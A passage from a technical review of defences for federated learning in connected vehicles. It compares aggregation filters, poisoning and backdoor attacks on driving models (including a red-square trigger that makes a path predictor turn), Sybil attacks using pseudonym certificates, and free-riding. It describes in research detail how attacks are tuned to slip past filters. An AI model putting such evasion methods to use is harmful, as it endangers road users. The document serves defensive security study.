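No rule can remove this problem completely, because an update slightly below the others could just as well come from an honest vehicle with slightly different data. Bareilles and colleagues show that with $f$ attackers among $m$ vehicles, the robustness coefficient of any rule is at least $f/(m-2f)$. This lower bound is 1/3 for one attacker among five vehicles. Among ten vehicles, it is 1/8 for one attacker and 2 for four, so protection gets much weaker as the attackers approach half. The coefficient is relative to the spread of the honest updates, so more varied honest data also leaves more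 room for an attacker.

More data in each vehicle helps. Yin and colleagues showed that with a fraction $\alpha$ of malicious participants and $s$ examples per participant, no method can guarantee an error much smaller than

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{sm}}.$$

Adding vehicles shrinks only the second term. The first term, which comes from the attackers, stays the same unless each vehicle has more examples or the fraction of malicious vehicles falls.

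### Comparison with a trusted update

The rules so far infer what is normal from the vehicles' own updates, so a malicious majority defeats them. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a small clean dataset instead. In each round the server trains on it, just as a vehicle would, and obtains a reference update $\Delta_0$. Each vehicle's update then gets a trust score based on the angle between the two:

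$$T_k=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\Delta_k\cdot\Delta_0}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right)$$

An update that points the same way as the reference scores 1. At 60 degrees it scores 0.5, and at 90 degrees or more it scores 0. The server rescales every update to the length of the reference, which removes any advantage from sending a huge one, and takes an average weighted by trust:

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_k T_k}\sum_k T_k\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k$$

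In the five-update example, suppose the reference is 1.0. The −8 update scores 0 because it points the wrong way. The honest updates all score 1 and are rescaled to 1.0, so the result is 1.0. An attacker's update of 0.7 also scores 1, but rescaling it to 1.0 makes it harmless. This result is a little misleading, because a model with one weight has only two directions. If the reference were 0.6, the result would be 0.6 whatever the honest vehicles sent. In a real model, the vehicles can influence the direction of the result, but the server's data still sets its length and limits which directions count.

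The method needs neither an honest majority nor an estimate of $f$. Cao and colleagues used fewer than 100 clean examples in some experiments, and they proved a limit on the error for any number of attackers. But for the proof they assumed that the clean examples and every vehicle's data come from the same distribution, and a hundred road pictures can't cover every kind of weather, road surface and junction. Each round, the server does one extra training run and one comparison per vehicle.

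### Testing each update on held-back data

A server with clean data can also try out each update and see whether the model improves. If $L$ is the model's loss (its average error) on the server's data, one such score is

$$L(w_t)-L(w_t+\Delta_k)-\rho\,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert^2$$

where the last term penalises very large updates. Zeno, a method of this kind, ranks the updates by score and drops a set number from the bottom. A simpler version accepts any update that lowers the loss.

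Suppose the current weight is 0 and the loss is the squared distance from 1.05. The starting loss is 1.10. The update −8 raises it to 81.9, so both versions reject that update. The update 0.7 lowers the loss to 0.12, so the simpler version accepts it. Zeno would rank 0.7 last and drop it if set to remove one update, but with that setting it would also drop an honest update in a round with no attacker.

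A loss test requires one run through the server's data for each vehicle, plus one with the unchanged model. It also rarely detects backdoors, which barely affect accuracy on clean data.

### Clustering and Isolation Forest

Clustering filters sort the updates into groups and then select which groups to keep. The simplest use K-means to divide the updates into two groups, so that each update lies as close as possible to its group's centre, and then keep the larger group. Each pass of K-means takes only two distance measurements per vehicle, but the method works only if most vehicles are honest.

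If the attacker in the example sends −8, K-means puts it alone in one group, and the other four updates average 1.05. If the attacker sends 0.7, the best split is {0.7, 0.9} and {1.0, 1.1, 1.2}, so the filter discards an honest vehicle's update along with the attacker's and returns 1.1. K-means has to make two groups even if all the vehicles are honest, and *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a basic weakness of the method.

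Density-based clustering groups updates that have enough close neighbours and labels isolated ones as outliers, without fixing the number of groups in advance. FLAME, for example, clusters updates by the angles between them, limits their size and adds random noise to the result (Mia and Amini, 2025, *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*). Updates in a tight cluster don't necessarily come from honest vehicles, because attackers who coordinate may send nearly identical updates, while honest vehicles with varied data send more scattered ones.

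Isolation Forest, a general method for finding outliers that dates from 2008, works without distances or clusters. It repeatedly cuts the data at random and counts how many cuts it takes to leave each point alone:

1. Take a random sample of the updates.
2. Pick one weight at random, then a random cutting value between the smallest and largest values of that weight.
3. Divide the updates at the cut, and repeat within each part until every update is alone.
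4. Build many such trees and calculate each update's average number of cuts, $\bar h$.

An outlier needs few cuts, because most random cuts fall in the empty space around it. With $\psi$ updates in each sample, the score is

$$S=2^{-\bar h/c(\psi)},\qquad c(\psi)=2H_{\psi-1}-\frac{2(\psi-1)}{\psi}$$

where $H_i = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1i$, and $c(\psi)$ is a standard reference value for the number of cuts. Scores close to 1 indicate an outlier, and scores well below 0.5 indicate an ordinary point.

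In the example, the gap next to −8 covers 8.9 of the 9.2 units between the smallest and largest updates, so the first cut isolates −8 about 97% of the time. Isolating it takes 1.03 cuts on average, which gives a score of 0.76 with $c(5)=2.57$. The honest updates score between 0.39 and 0.47. If the attacker sends 0.7 instead of −8, its update scores 0.62 and the honest update of 1.2 scores 0.55. A threshold of 0.6 would separate them, but the aggregator has no basis for choosing 0.6 over 0.5 or 0.7.

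Isolation Forest is fast because it never compares pairs of updates. But in a model with a million weights, one of its random cuts may easily fall on a weight the attacker didn't change, so compressing the updates first makes sense. In one experiment with malicious and selfish vehicles, a smart contract runs this filter.

### What each filter needs

| Filter | What the aggregator must supply | Attackers it can tolerate | Main work per round |
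|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Nothing beyond the updates | Fewer than half | Sort $m$ values for each weight |
| Trimmed mean | An upper bound on attackers | Up to $b$, which must be less than half of $m$ | Sort $m$ values for each weight |
| Krum and Multi-Krum | An upper bound on attackers | $2f+2<m$ | Compare every pair of updates |
| FLTrust | Clean data that resembles the fleet's | No fixed limit | One training run, $m$ comparisons |
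| Loss test | Clean data, and a threshold or a number to drop | No fixed limit with a threshold | $m$ runs through the clean data |
| K-means | Nothing beyond the updates | Fewer than half | Repeated comparison with two centres |
| Isolation Forest | A score threshold | A minority that stands apart from the rest | Build and search random trees |

All of these filters also need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Multiparty computation can solve this by having several servers run the filter jointly without any of them seeing a vehicle's update. Mia and Amini tested FLTrust this way on traffic-light images.

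### Honest vehicles that look like outliers

Suppose ten honest vehicles train a model with two weights, one that matters on dry roads and one that matters on snow. Nine have driven only on dry roads and send the update (1, 0). The tenth has driven on snow and sends (0, 1). Plain averaging gives (0.9, 0.1), so the model learns a little about snow.

All the filters above tend to remove that contribution. The median is (1, 0), and so is the mean after trimming one value at each end. Krum selects one of the nine identical updates, and Multi-Krum drops the tenth if it is set to expect one attacker. K-means puts the snow vehicle in the smaller group, and Isolation Forest gives it the highest anomaly score. If the server's clean data comes from dry roads, FLTrust gives the snow update a trust score of 0, and a loss test shows no improvement from it.

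The filter is likely to reject the snow vehicle's update again in the next round. As the model gets better on dry roads, the other nine updates shrink towards zero, while the snow vehicle's update stays large because the model hasn't learned from it, so it looks more and more like an attack. The finished model then fails in snow, where drivers have the least experience of their own and would benefit most from other vehicles' data. Overall accuracy may barely drop if few of the test pictures show snow.

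The median can fail even when no vehicle is unusual. If three vehicles send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing. This could be a serious problem for systems like that of Yan and colleagues, in which vehicles upload their largest changes first. If each vehicle uploads only a tenth of its entries before driving away, most vehicles will send nothing for most weights, and a median that counts missing entries as zeros would be zero for those weights.

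Filtering can lower accuracy even when there are no attackers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained an image classifier with 20 honest participants on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Plain averaging reached 82.0% accuracy, the trimmed mean 81.2% and FLTrust 80.6%, but Krum reached only 73.5% and the median 62.1%. Krum's loss is unsurprising because it discards 19 of the 20 updates in every round.

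Mia and Amini found an even larger loss of accuracy with traffic-light pictures divided unevenly among 20 simulated vehicles. With no attack, plain averaging reached 99.7% accuracy and several filters did about as well, but a filter called FoolsGold reached only 51.2%. FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose past updates are similar, on the theory that attackers working together send similar updates. Honest cars that see the same kinds of traffic light can also send similar updates. The same 51.2% recurs for another filter and under several attacks, so the failed models were probably giving one answer to almost every picture.

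An aggregator could loosen the filter, but that would also make it easier for attackers to get harmful updates accepted. It could instead look for better evidence that an unusual update is honest, as one of the newest filters does.

### Attackers that vary their behaviour

Zhang, Yang and colleagues designed EnCAgg for attackers that send honest updates in some rounds and poisoned ones in others. A fixed estimate of $f$ is then wrong in most rounds. Their filter needs no such estimate, but the server must know at least two vehicles that are certainly honest. A carmaker might use its own test cars. Each round has five steps:

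1. Compress every update to two numbers, using the two directions in which the updates differ most.
2. Measure the distances between the known honest vehicles and choose a fairly short one as the clustering radius. The experiments used the 20th percentile.
3. Cluster the updates by density and use the known vehicles to identify the honest cluster. Remove members that are more than three radii from every known honest vehicle, so that attackers can't extend the cluster with a chain of updates. Reject the other clusters but keep the isolated updates for now.
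4. Have a small neural network generate artificial updates around the edge of the honest cluster, then cluster again. An honest outlier near the edge can now join the cluster through these artificial neighbours. Reject everything still outside.
5. Average the surviving original updates, giving each vehicle equal weight so that nobody gains by lying about how much data it has.

On CIFAR-10 without attackers, EnCAgg reached 81.6% accuracy, close to plain averaging. Against an attack that hides small changes within the normal spread of honest updates, it reached 81.0% with 10% malicious participants and 80.7% with 60%. The attackers behaved honestly in some rounds, so the share of poisoned updates was at most 60% and would have been lower in many rounds.

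The artificial updates in step 4 are the most original part of the design, but they seem to contribute little. In a test on news recommendations, removing them lowered performance by about 0.1 points, while removing the compression lowered it by about 0.7. The filter probably relies mostly on the known honest vehicles. This also limits how much it can help a car with rare data, since an honest update that is far from all of theirs still looks malicious.

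### A filter tested on a simulated highway

Zhang, Fang and colleagues built a filter called SecApp for cars that learn to brake and accelerate by trial and error (*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Honest updates vary more in this kind of training because each car learns from the situations its own actions create. The cars practise in a digital twin, a simulation based on a real stretch of the I-695 highway in Baltimore that the researchers filmed with drones.

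The server first looks for updates that have more than half of all updates within a distance $\psi$ of them. Among these it picks the one nearest their average as the centre, $\Delta_c$. It then compares every update with the previous round's combined update, $g_{t-1}$, and keeps update $k$ if

$$\lVert\Delta_k-g_{t-1}\rVert\le\lambda\,\lVert\Delta_c-g_{t-1}\rVert.$$

The server averages the updates that pass. The experiments used $\psi=1$ and $\lambda=10$. With these settings and a previous result of 1.2, the filter rejects −8 in the five-update example and returns 1.05. If that update is 0.7 instead, the filter accepts it and returns 0.98, the same as plain averaging.

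With ten learning agents, two of them malicious, the trained cars avoided a collision in 100% of more than 50,000 simulated scenarios under each of eight attacks meant to degrade driving in general. SecApp wrongly rejected between 0.4% and 3.8% of honest agents, depending on the attack, and 2.5% with no attack. It used 10 seconds of computing time over 2,000 rounds. Its performance dropped sharply when more than half of the agents were malicious, so it needs an honest majority.

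An overly strict filter can make the cars unsafe even without an attacker. When Zhang, Fang and colleagues reduced $\psi$ to 0.1 with no attacker present, the no-collision rate fell from 100% to 82%, which they attribute to the filter rejecting too many honest updates. They consider a system ready for use only if the rate is at least 99.95%.

The digital twin provides the training and test scenarios but is not used to decide which updates to keep. The filter uses only the current updates and the previous result, so an ordinary server could run it for cars that learn in some other way.

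## How well do the filters hold against attackers who adapt?

An attacker who expects a filter can design an update to get past it. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) tested such attacks on a model that predicts a car's path from a camera image, as 17 points on the road ahead. The images came from the Zenseact Open Dataset, which contains traffic scenes from 14 European countries.

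The simulated fleet had 40 vehicles, four of them malicious, and trained for 30 rounds. The server picked ten vehicles at random each round. Every vehicle had 60 new images per round, because a real car may have to delete old images to make room for new ones.

### FLStealth

The first attack, FLStealth, tries to ruin the model while sending updates that look honest. The attacker starts with two copies of the global model and trains one of them normally, which gives the honest weights $\theta_H$. It then trains the other copy, $\theta_B$, to minimise

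$$-\kappa\,\ell(\theta_B)+\text{MSE}(\theta_H,\theta_B)$$

where $\ell(\theta_B)$ is the poisoned copy's prediction error and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of weights. The first term rewards bad predictions, and the second penalises any departure from the honest weights. The constant $\kappa$ sets the balance. Garg and colleagues used $10^{-9}$, because the difference between the weights is tiny compared with the prediction error.

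The table compares FLStealth with three older attacks. Label flipping multiplied the true paths by −100, gradient ascent trained the model to make larger errors without hiding it, and model shuffling rearranged rows of the model's weights. Each figure is the global model's error on test images over the last ten rounds, averaged over ten runs. Lower error means the attack did less damage.

| Filter | No attack | Label flipping | Gradient ascent | Model shuffling | FLStealth |
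|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 7.92 | 250 | 4.40 | 3.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Krum | 3.56 | 3.38 | 3.52 | 3.46 | 5.42 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 4.69 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 4.02 | 7.55 | 3.18 | 3.3 × 10⁶ |
| PCA Defense | 3.26 | 3.40 | 4.74 | 3.19 | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.77 | 3.13 | 484 |
| LFR | 3.06 | 3.06 | 3.99 | 3.07 | 42.5 |
| Loss Defense | 3.03 | 3.07 | 3.10 | 4.44 | 3.03 |
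| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

The errors can be this large because a predicted point can be any distance from the road, whereas a classifier's error rate can't exceed 100%. One disastrous run can also dominate an average of ten. Errors of 484 and 3.4 × 10¹¹ both show that the attack destroyed the model in at least some runs, but the difference between them means little.

Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, PCA Defense and FLTrust check for updates that differ from the others or from a trusted one. The FLStealth attack keeps that difference small, so it partly evades them. Krum and Multi-Krum limited the damage best, but they also had the highest errors when there was no attack.

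Loss Defense tests each vehicle's model on the server's own clean images and drops the four with the largest errors. FLStealth has to increase the error to do harm, so this test catches it. But the attacker had not adapted to this filter. Garg and colleagues note that a smaller $\kappa$ would make the attack more likely to pass Loss Defense but would also weaken its effect.

Model shuffling got past Loss Defense. The shuffled model predicts well on its own and does damage only when the server averages it with the others. LFR (loss-function-based rejection) covers this case by measuring how the combined model changes when it leaves out a vehicle's update. But if two attackers' updates partly cancel out, removing either one makes the combined model worse, so LFR keeps both and removes four honest vehicles, which raises the attackers' share from two in ten to two in six.

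LossFusion runs Loss Defense and LFR separately and keeps whichever resulting model has the lower error on the server's images, so an attacker has to get past both. LossFusion's error stayed within 0.1 of the no-attack level in every column, the best overall result in the table.

### A trigger that makes the car turn

The Off-Track Attack installs a backdoor by pasting a red square, a tenth of the image's height, at a random position in 30% of the attacker's training images and moving the last five points of the true path so that the car turns right. The model didn't learn the trigger if too few images were poisoned, but poisoning too many made the attacker easy to identify. A square in the centre of the image worked best, but the researchers rejected it because a real attacker would have to stand in the road.

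The next table compares the error on ordinary images with the error on the same images after the researchers added the square. A large gap suggests the backdoor works.

| Filter | Ordinary images | With the trigger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.39 |
| LFR | 2.92 | 3.31 | 0.39 |
| None | 3.19 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| PCA Defense | 3.27 | 3.48 | 0.21 |
| LossFusion | 3.08 | 3.28 | 0.20 |
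| Loss Defense | 2.99 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.24 | 3.30 | 0.06 |

(The paper prints a gap of 0.33 for LFR, but its own two scores differ by 0.39.)

These gaps are a poor measure of the danger. The error is averaged over 17 points, and the attack moves only five of them, so a swerve can produce a small gap. When Garg and colleagues looked at individual predictions under Multi-Krum, which has the smallest gap, the car still turned at the trigger. On the other hand, a red square might slightly raise an unpoisoned model's error by hiding part of the scene, and the paper gives no figure for that.

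The paper is also inconsistent about how well the filters worked. It calls Loss Defense and LossFusion effective against the backdoor, then concludes that no existing defence countered it. A small test with a real photograph supports the second claim. The researchers showed a model trained under LossFusion a photograph of a road in Singapore, where a person was holding up a computer screen with the trigger on it. The predicted path went right, the opposite of the intended direction. When they edited the person out, the prediction was reasonable. The test used only one scene, but LossFusion was the filter that had done best against the other attacks.

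Both kinds of filter miss the backdoor. Seventy per cent of the attacker's images are clean, so its update is close to an honest one and passes a similarity test. The server's test images contain no red squares, so the poisoned model predicts them well and passes a loss test too.

The attackers managed this although many rounds had no attacker in them. The probability that a random ten of the 40 vehicles includes none of the four attackers is

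$$\binom{36}{10}\bigg/\binom{40}{10}\approx 0.30.$$

About 44% of rounds have one attacker, 21% have two and 4% have three or four, so attackers take part in about 21 of the 30 rounds. If a filter had an independent 95% chance of stopping the backdoor in each of those rounds, it would have a 66% chance of missing it at least once.

A single poisoned update that gets past the filter can be enough to spread a backdoor, because the server sends the resulting model to every vehicle as the starting point for the next round. Honest vehicles have no images with the trigger, so their training does nothing specific to remove the backdoor. Garg and colleagues add that the attacker may then get past the filter more easily the next time. An ordinary backdoor can still fade as honest training changes the weights it relies on. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe an attack called Neurotoxin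 that counters this by changing only weights that honest participants rarely update.

Garg and colleagues gave the filters several advantages. They split the images among vehicles at random, which made honest updates much more alike than they would be on real roads, and they acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Four of the filters also relied on clean data held by the server. Finally, they configured the filters for four attackers, the true number, which a real server wouldn't know.

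That last setting was less helpful than it sounds because the average round had only one attacker, so a filter that dropped four updates usually dropped at least three honest ones. This does little harm when all the vehicles have similar data, but it could do a lot when they don't. Krum's guarantee also doesn't cover this setting, since it allows at most three attackers among ten updates. Even so, I expect most of these filters to do worse on a real fleet than in this table.

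### Broader tests

Mia and Amini ran seven poisoning attacks against 14 ways of combining updates on their traffic-light pictures, with five of the 20 vehicles malicious. Several of the attacks were designed to beat a particular filter. The one aimed at Krum cut its accuracy from 98.4% to 84.3%, while the one aimed at FLTrust barely affected it. FLTrust, FLAME, SignGuard and DnC (which removes updates that stand out along the direction in which the updates vary most) stayed above 98% under every attack.

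This is weak evidence that the filters help, because plain averaging also kept at least 98.0% accuracy under six of the seven attacks. Its accuracy fell to 51.3% under the seventh, the scaling attack. That attack also plants a backdoor, but the study reports only overall accuracy, not how often the backdoor's trigger worked.

The benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues is harder and much larger, with 15 attacks, 17 defences and 2,040 combinations of settings. It uses handwritten digits and the small CIFAR-10 pictures, not driving data. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight model-poisoning attacks when participants train for several passes between uploads. "Uneven" means the mix of classes differed between participants.

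| Filter | Digits, even | Digits, uneven | Pictures, even | Pictures, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 75.1% | 56.5% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Median | 85.9% | 59.7% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.1% | 48.8% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 72.0% | 45.8% | 73.7% | 57.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 65.5% | 47.0% | 73.6% | 71.5% |
| FLAME | 85.9% | 70.9% | 75.3% | 68.0% |
| DnC | 97.6% | 74.5% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
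| FLTrust | 93.3% | 90.8% | 72.7% | 70.8% |

Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data. The digit results support this, since every method in the table except FLTrust lost between 15 and 26 points, and three of the filters did worse than plain averaging. On pictures, though, the median, Multi-Krum and DnC lost about two points or less. The picture results got much worse when participants uploaded after every training step, with DnC falling from 75.2% to 52.3%. The conclusion is therefore too sweeping, but a filter that works on evenly divided data may not work on a fleet's data.

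The benchmark also shows that attacks designed to avoid detection can do less damage. On images, sending random noise cut average accuracy across all defences from 71% without an attack to 50%. A Little Is Enough, an attack that keeps its changes within the normal spread of honest updates, cut it only to 70%. The benchmark's designers attribute this small drop partly to poor automatic tuning of the attack.

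### Attackers that don't communicate

Many of the stronger attacks require malicious participants to share information about their updates. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, removed that requirement. In their attack, each compromised device works alone and doesn't know which filter the server uses. It first trains honestly, which gives a result $\phi_b$, and then sends

$$\phi_m=\phi_b-\mu\,\frac{\phi_b}{\lVert\phi_b\rVert}.$$

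This moves the honest result a distance $\mu$ in a harmful direction. The difficulty is choosing $\mu$, since a large value looks suspicious and a small one does little. The attacker estimates it from the global models it has already received:

1. For each weight, list how much the global model changed in every past round.
2. Take the median of those changes, and the typical distance from that median.
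3. Add the median to four times the typical distance.
4. Combine the results for all the weights into a single length, which is $\mu$.

The idea is that the changes in the global model reveal roughly how much variation the server accepts.

With 20% of participants malicious, the attack lowered plain averaging's accuracy on handwritten digits by 81 percentage points. SignGuard also lost 81 points and FLAME lost 79, although both had worked almost perfectly in Mia and Amini's test. The trimmed mean lost 15 points, Multi-Krum 13, the median 12 and FLTrust 7. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean lost 51 points, the median 26, Multi-Krum 22 and FLTrust 9. Several defences, including FLAME and SignGuard, failed on digits even when only 5% of participants were malicious.

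FLTrust thus comes out best in this test and among the best in the benchmark, yet the FLStealth attack destroyed the model FLTrust was protecting. How well FLTrust works also depends on the server's clean data. Accuracy on a shopping dataset dropped from 73.9% to 61.9% when Mouri and colleagues made that data less representative. When Mia and Amini ran FLTrust under multiparty computation to protect privacy, 50 rounds took 14 hours, compared with four hours for plain averaging.

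### How many vehicles can an attacker control?

All these experiments give the attacker a large share of the participants. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that this is unrealistic. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. By the same reasoning, an attacker with the 10% share used in Garg and colleagues' experiment would control 100,000 cars in a fleet of a million.

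Shejwalkar and colleagues tested much smaller shares of malicious participants. When 0.1% of participants poisoned their data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. With 1% malicious participants, attacks on robust filters lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Limiting the size of each update worked as well as the sophisticated filters, and limiting how much data each participant could contribute worked well against data poisoning.

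Their claim that even plain averaging is highly robust is harder to accept. When 0.01% of participants, equivalent to 100 cars in a million, altered their updates directly, accuracy on a handwriting dataset fell from 83.4% to 73.4%. They also studied only attacks that lower general accuracy, so we can learn little about backdoors from their results.

Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough. They argue that malware or a compromised software update could infect many devices at once, and that the infected devices wouldn't need to coordinate. Their experiments mostly used 20% malicious participants and never fewer than 1%, so the results don't contradict the earlier ones. The two sides disagree about how many devices an attacker can reach. Cars of one make often share software, so a single flaw could expose a large part of a fleet, but there is no record of anyone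 using such a flaw to poison a shared driving model.

On roads, the attackers' share of the whole fleet may also be the wrong measure. Suppose 0.1% of cars are malicious and a roadside unit combines updates from ten cars at a time. A random group of ten has only about a 1% chance of including an attacker, but when it does, that attacker is 10% of the group. An attacker can also park two or three cars beside one roadside unit, where they will be a large minority in every round. This local influence shrinks if a cloud server later averages the results from many roadside units, but not if the roadside unit trains its own model, as in the system of Yan and colleagues.

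### One car posing as many

An attacker may not need many cars. In a Sybil attack, one participant joins under several identities. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) cites an early experiment in which two such identities were enough to make a shared model classify the digit 1 as 7.

An attacker that reports under many identities undermines any filter that relies on an honest majority. If nine honest cars and one attacker report to a roadside unit, and the attacker uses ten identities, it sends ten of the nineteen updates and controls the median. Krum and clustering fail in much the same way. FoolsGold tries to counter this by giving less weight to similar updates, but the attacker can add small differences to each copy, as *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) assumes in its threat model.

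Connected cars have an unusual problem here because their security system gives each car many identities on purpose. Cars sign their safety messages with digital certificates, and a car that always used the same one would be easy to track. It therefore rotates among pseudonym certificates, which don't reveal who owns it. In the American design that Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018) describe in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, a car has at least 20 certificates that are all valid for the same week, and it might switch every five minutes. (V2X, or vehicle-to-everything, covers radio messages between cars, roadside equipment and other road users.)

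The designers knew that giving each car 20 certificates valid at the same time makes Sybil attacks possible. They could have made each certificate valid for its own five minutes, but a car would then need 105,120 certificates a year. It might have to store three years' supply, and more than 95% would go unused because most cars are parked most of the time. Brecht and colleagues judged the storage too expensive and accepted the risk. In a group with nine honest cars, one compromised car using all 20 certificates could appear as 20 of the 29 members, or 69%.

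European proposals vary more. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) found pools of between 10 and 100 certificates a week, and one scheme that allows only one certificate at a time. The question still seems open in Europe, since the standards body ETSI reissued its report in 2025 as a *Pre-standardization study on pseudonym change management*.

One way to limit a car to one identity at a time is to give it certificates whose lifetimes don't overlap. *Security and Privacy in Vehicular Social Networks* (2020) points out that a car could still request a set from each of several issuers, and describes a single-use ticket that works with only one issuer as a remedy. Another way is to put a tamper-resistant chip in the car that signs under only one certificate at a time, which helps as long as the attacker can't break into the chip.

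Roadside units can also look for physical signs of fake identities. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) notes that all of a car's messages come from one radio, however many identities it claims. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) has vehicles sign a record of where they have been, which roadside units check. Both methods target false safety messages, but a roadside unit could plausibly use them before accepting model updates.

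Even if a car's pseudonym certificates are never valid at the same time, the car can look like a new participant every five minutes, which makes it hard for a filter to use past behaviour. The simplest solution may be to reject pseudonym certificates for training. The American system also has identification certificates for when a car must identify itself, such as when entering a restricted road. An aggregator that required one could count each car once, but it would also learn which cars trained where and when.

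A ledger alone doesn't remove the problem, because an attacker may be able to create any number of accounts. The health-records system addresses this with a registry on the ledger that admits only authorised identities. Its protection therefore depends on whoever authorises those identities, and an ordinary server could check the same list.

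## What does a free-riding vehicle send, and how can it be caught?

A list of authorised vehicles can stop one car from posing as twenty, but it can't show whether a car on the list has done any training. A free-rider can make up its update. Lin, Du and Liu (2019) were the first to study the problem, in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*. The likely motives they gave are that the participant has no data it can or wants to use, or that it wants to save computing power.

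A free-rider uses the shared model, so it benefits if the model turns out well. Its updates are therefore meant to be harmless, which makes it harder to notice than a poisoner.

### The usual fabrications

In the table, $w_t$ is the global model at the start of the round and $\varepsilon$ is random noise.

| What the vehicle does | Update it sends | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the global model unchanged | $0$ | Every entry is zero |
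| Adds noise to the global model | $\varepsilon$ | The direction is random and the size may be wrong |
| Replays the last global change | $w_t-w_{t-1}$ | Two vehicles doing this send identical updates |
| Replays it with noise | $w_t-w_{t-1}+\varepsilon$ | It still resembles the last global change |
| Trains on less data than it claims | A real update from few examples | Very little in any one round |
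| Copies vehicle $j$, usually with noise | $\Delta_j+\varepsilon$ | It resembles vehicle $j$'s update |

A free-rider's noise has to look like the randomness in honest training. In *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021) had their free-riders measure how much the global model changed in the first round and start with noise of that size. The free-riders then reduced the noise over time because honest updates tend to shrink.

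Lin and colleagues introduced a free-riding attack that replays the last global change. It is more convincing because that change is the average of everyone's updates from the previous round. But the vehicle needs two successive global models to compute it, and a car that passes a roadside unit for a single round receives only one. A car that returns after ten rounds has two models, but their difference covers ten rounds of training. When Lin and colleagues had participants join only some rounds, the replayed updates were visibly larger than honest ones, and their detector caught all 20 free-riders.

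A vehicle can also do a little real training and exaggerate the amount, as *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) describes. A car with 50 examples could copy each one 20 times, report 1,000 and get 20 times the influence it should have in a weighted average. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulated such a free-rider among five participants. Its test often missed the free-rider early in training and did better later. Giving every vehicle equal weight removes the extra influence, but a free-rider can still do less training than it reports, and only something like a random audit of the training could reveal that.

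### Cars with no data and cars that stop training

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* distinguishes anonymous free-riders, which have nothing to contribute, from selfish ones, which have data and computing power but withhold them. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, calls free-riders static if they never train and dynamic if they train honestly at first and stop later, perhaps only in some rounds.

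A car might train while charging, then fake its updates while driving. Such a car is harder to catch than one with no data because it starts with a good record and can imitate its own honest updates. It can also do more damage because the training loses its data.

### How much damage does free-riding do?

Suppose $m$ equally weighted vehicles report and $r$ of them return the global model unchanged. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average of the honest updates, the new model is

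$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_{\text{honest}}\Delta_k+r\cdot 0\Big)=w_t+\frac{m-r}{m}\,\bar\Delta.$$

With three free-riders among ten vehicles, the model moves in the same direction but only 70% as far. Suppose a full step closes half the remaining distance to the best model. Reducing that distance to 1% of its starting value then takes 7 rounds without free-riders, 11 rounds when 30% of the vehicles free-ride, and 90 rounds when 90% do.

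If the free-riders add independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each weight, the average picks up noise with variance

$$\frac{r\sigma^2}{m^2}.$$

When three of ten vehicles free-ride, this variance is $0.03\sigma^2$, so the typical error is about 17% of the noise that one free-rider adds. Later rounds gradually correct the error, but the free-riders keep adding new noise.

Fraboni and colleagues worked out where this ends up. They assumed that each participant's loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, and proved that the global model converges on average to the one the honest participants would have trained by themselves. It also fluctuates around that model. If one free-rider claims a fraction $q$ of all the examples and adds noise with variance $\varphi^2$, the noise contributes a long-run variance of

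$$\frac{q^2\varphi^2}{1-(a+q)^2}$$

where $a$ is close to zero if honest participants train for many passes each round. With $a=0$, a free-rider that claims 10% of the examples adds about $0.01\varphi^2$. One that claims half adds $0.33\varphi^2$, and one that claims 90% adds $4.3\varphi^2$. If the free-rider reduces its noise to zero over time, this contribution vanishes too.

The experiments used five honest participants and one, five or 45 free-riders. When the task was to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays and poems, five free-riders slowed training slightly, while 45 made it impractically slow. Final accuracy was in the normal range even with 45, but mainly because accuracy levels off early on this task.

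Replaying the last global change may cost even less. If $\bar\Delta_t$ is the honest average in round $t$, and $r$ vehicles replay the previous step $s_{t-1}$, the new step is

$$s_t=\frac{m-r}{m}\,\bar\Delta_t+\frac{r}{m}\,s_{t-1}.$$

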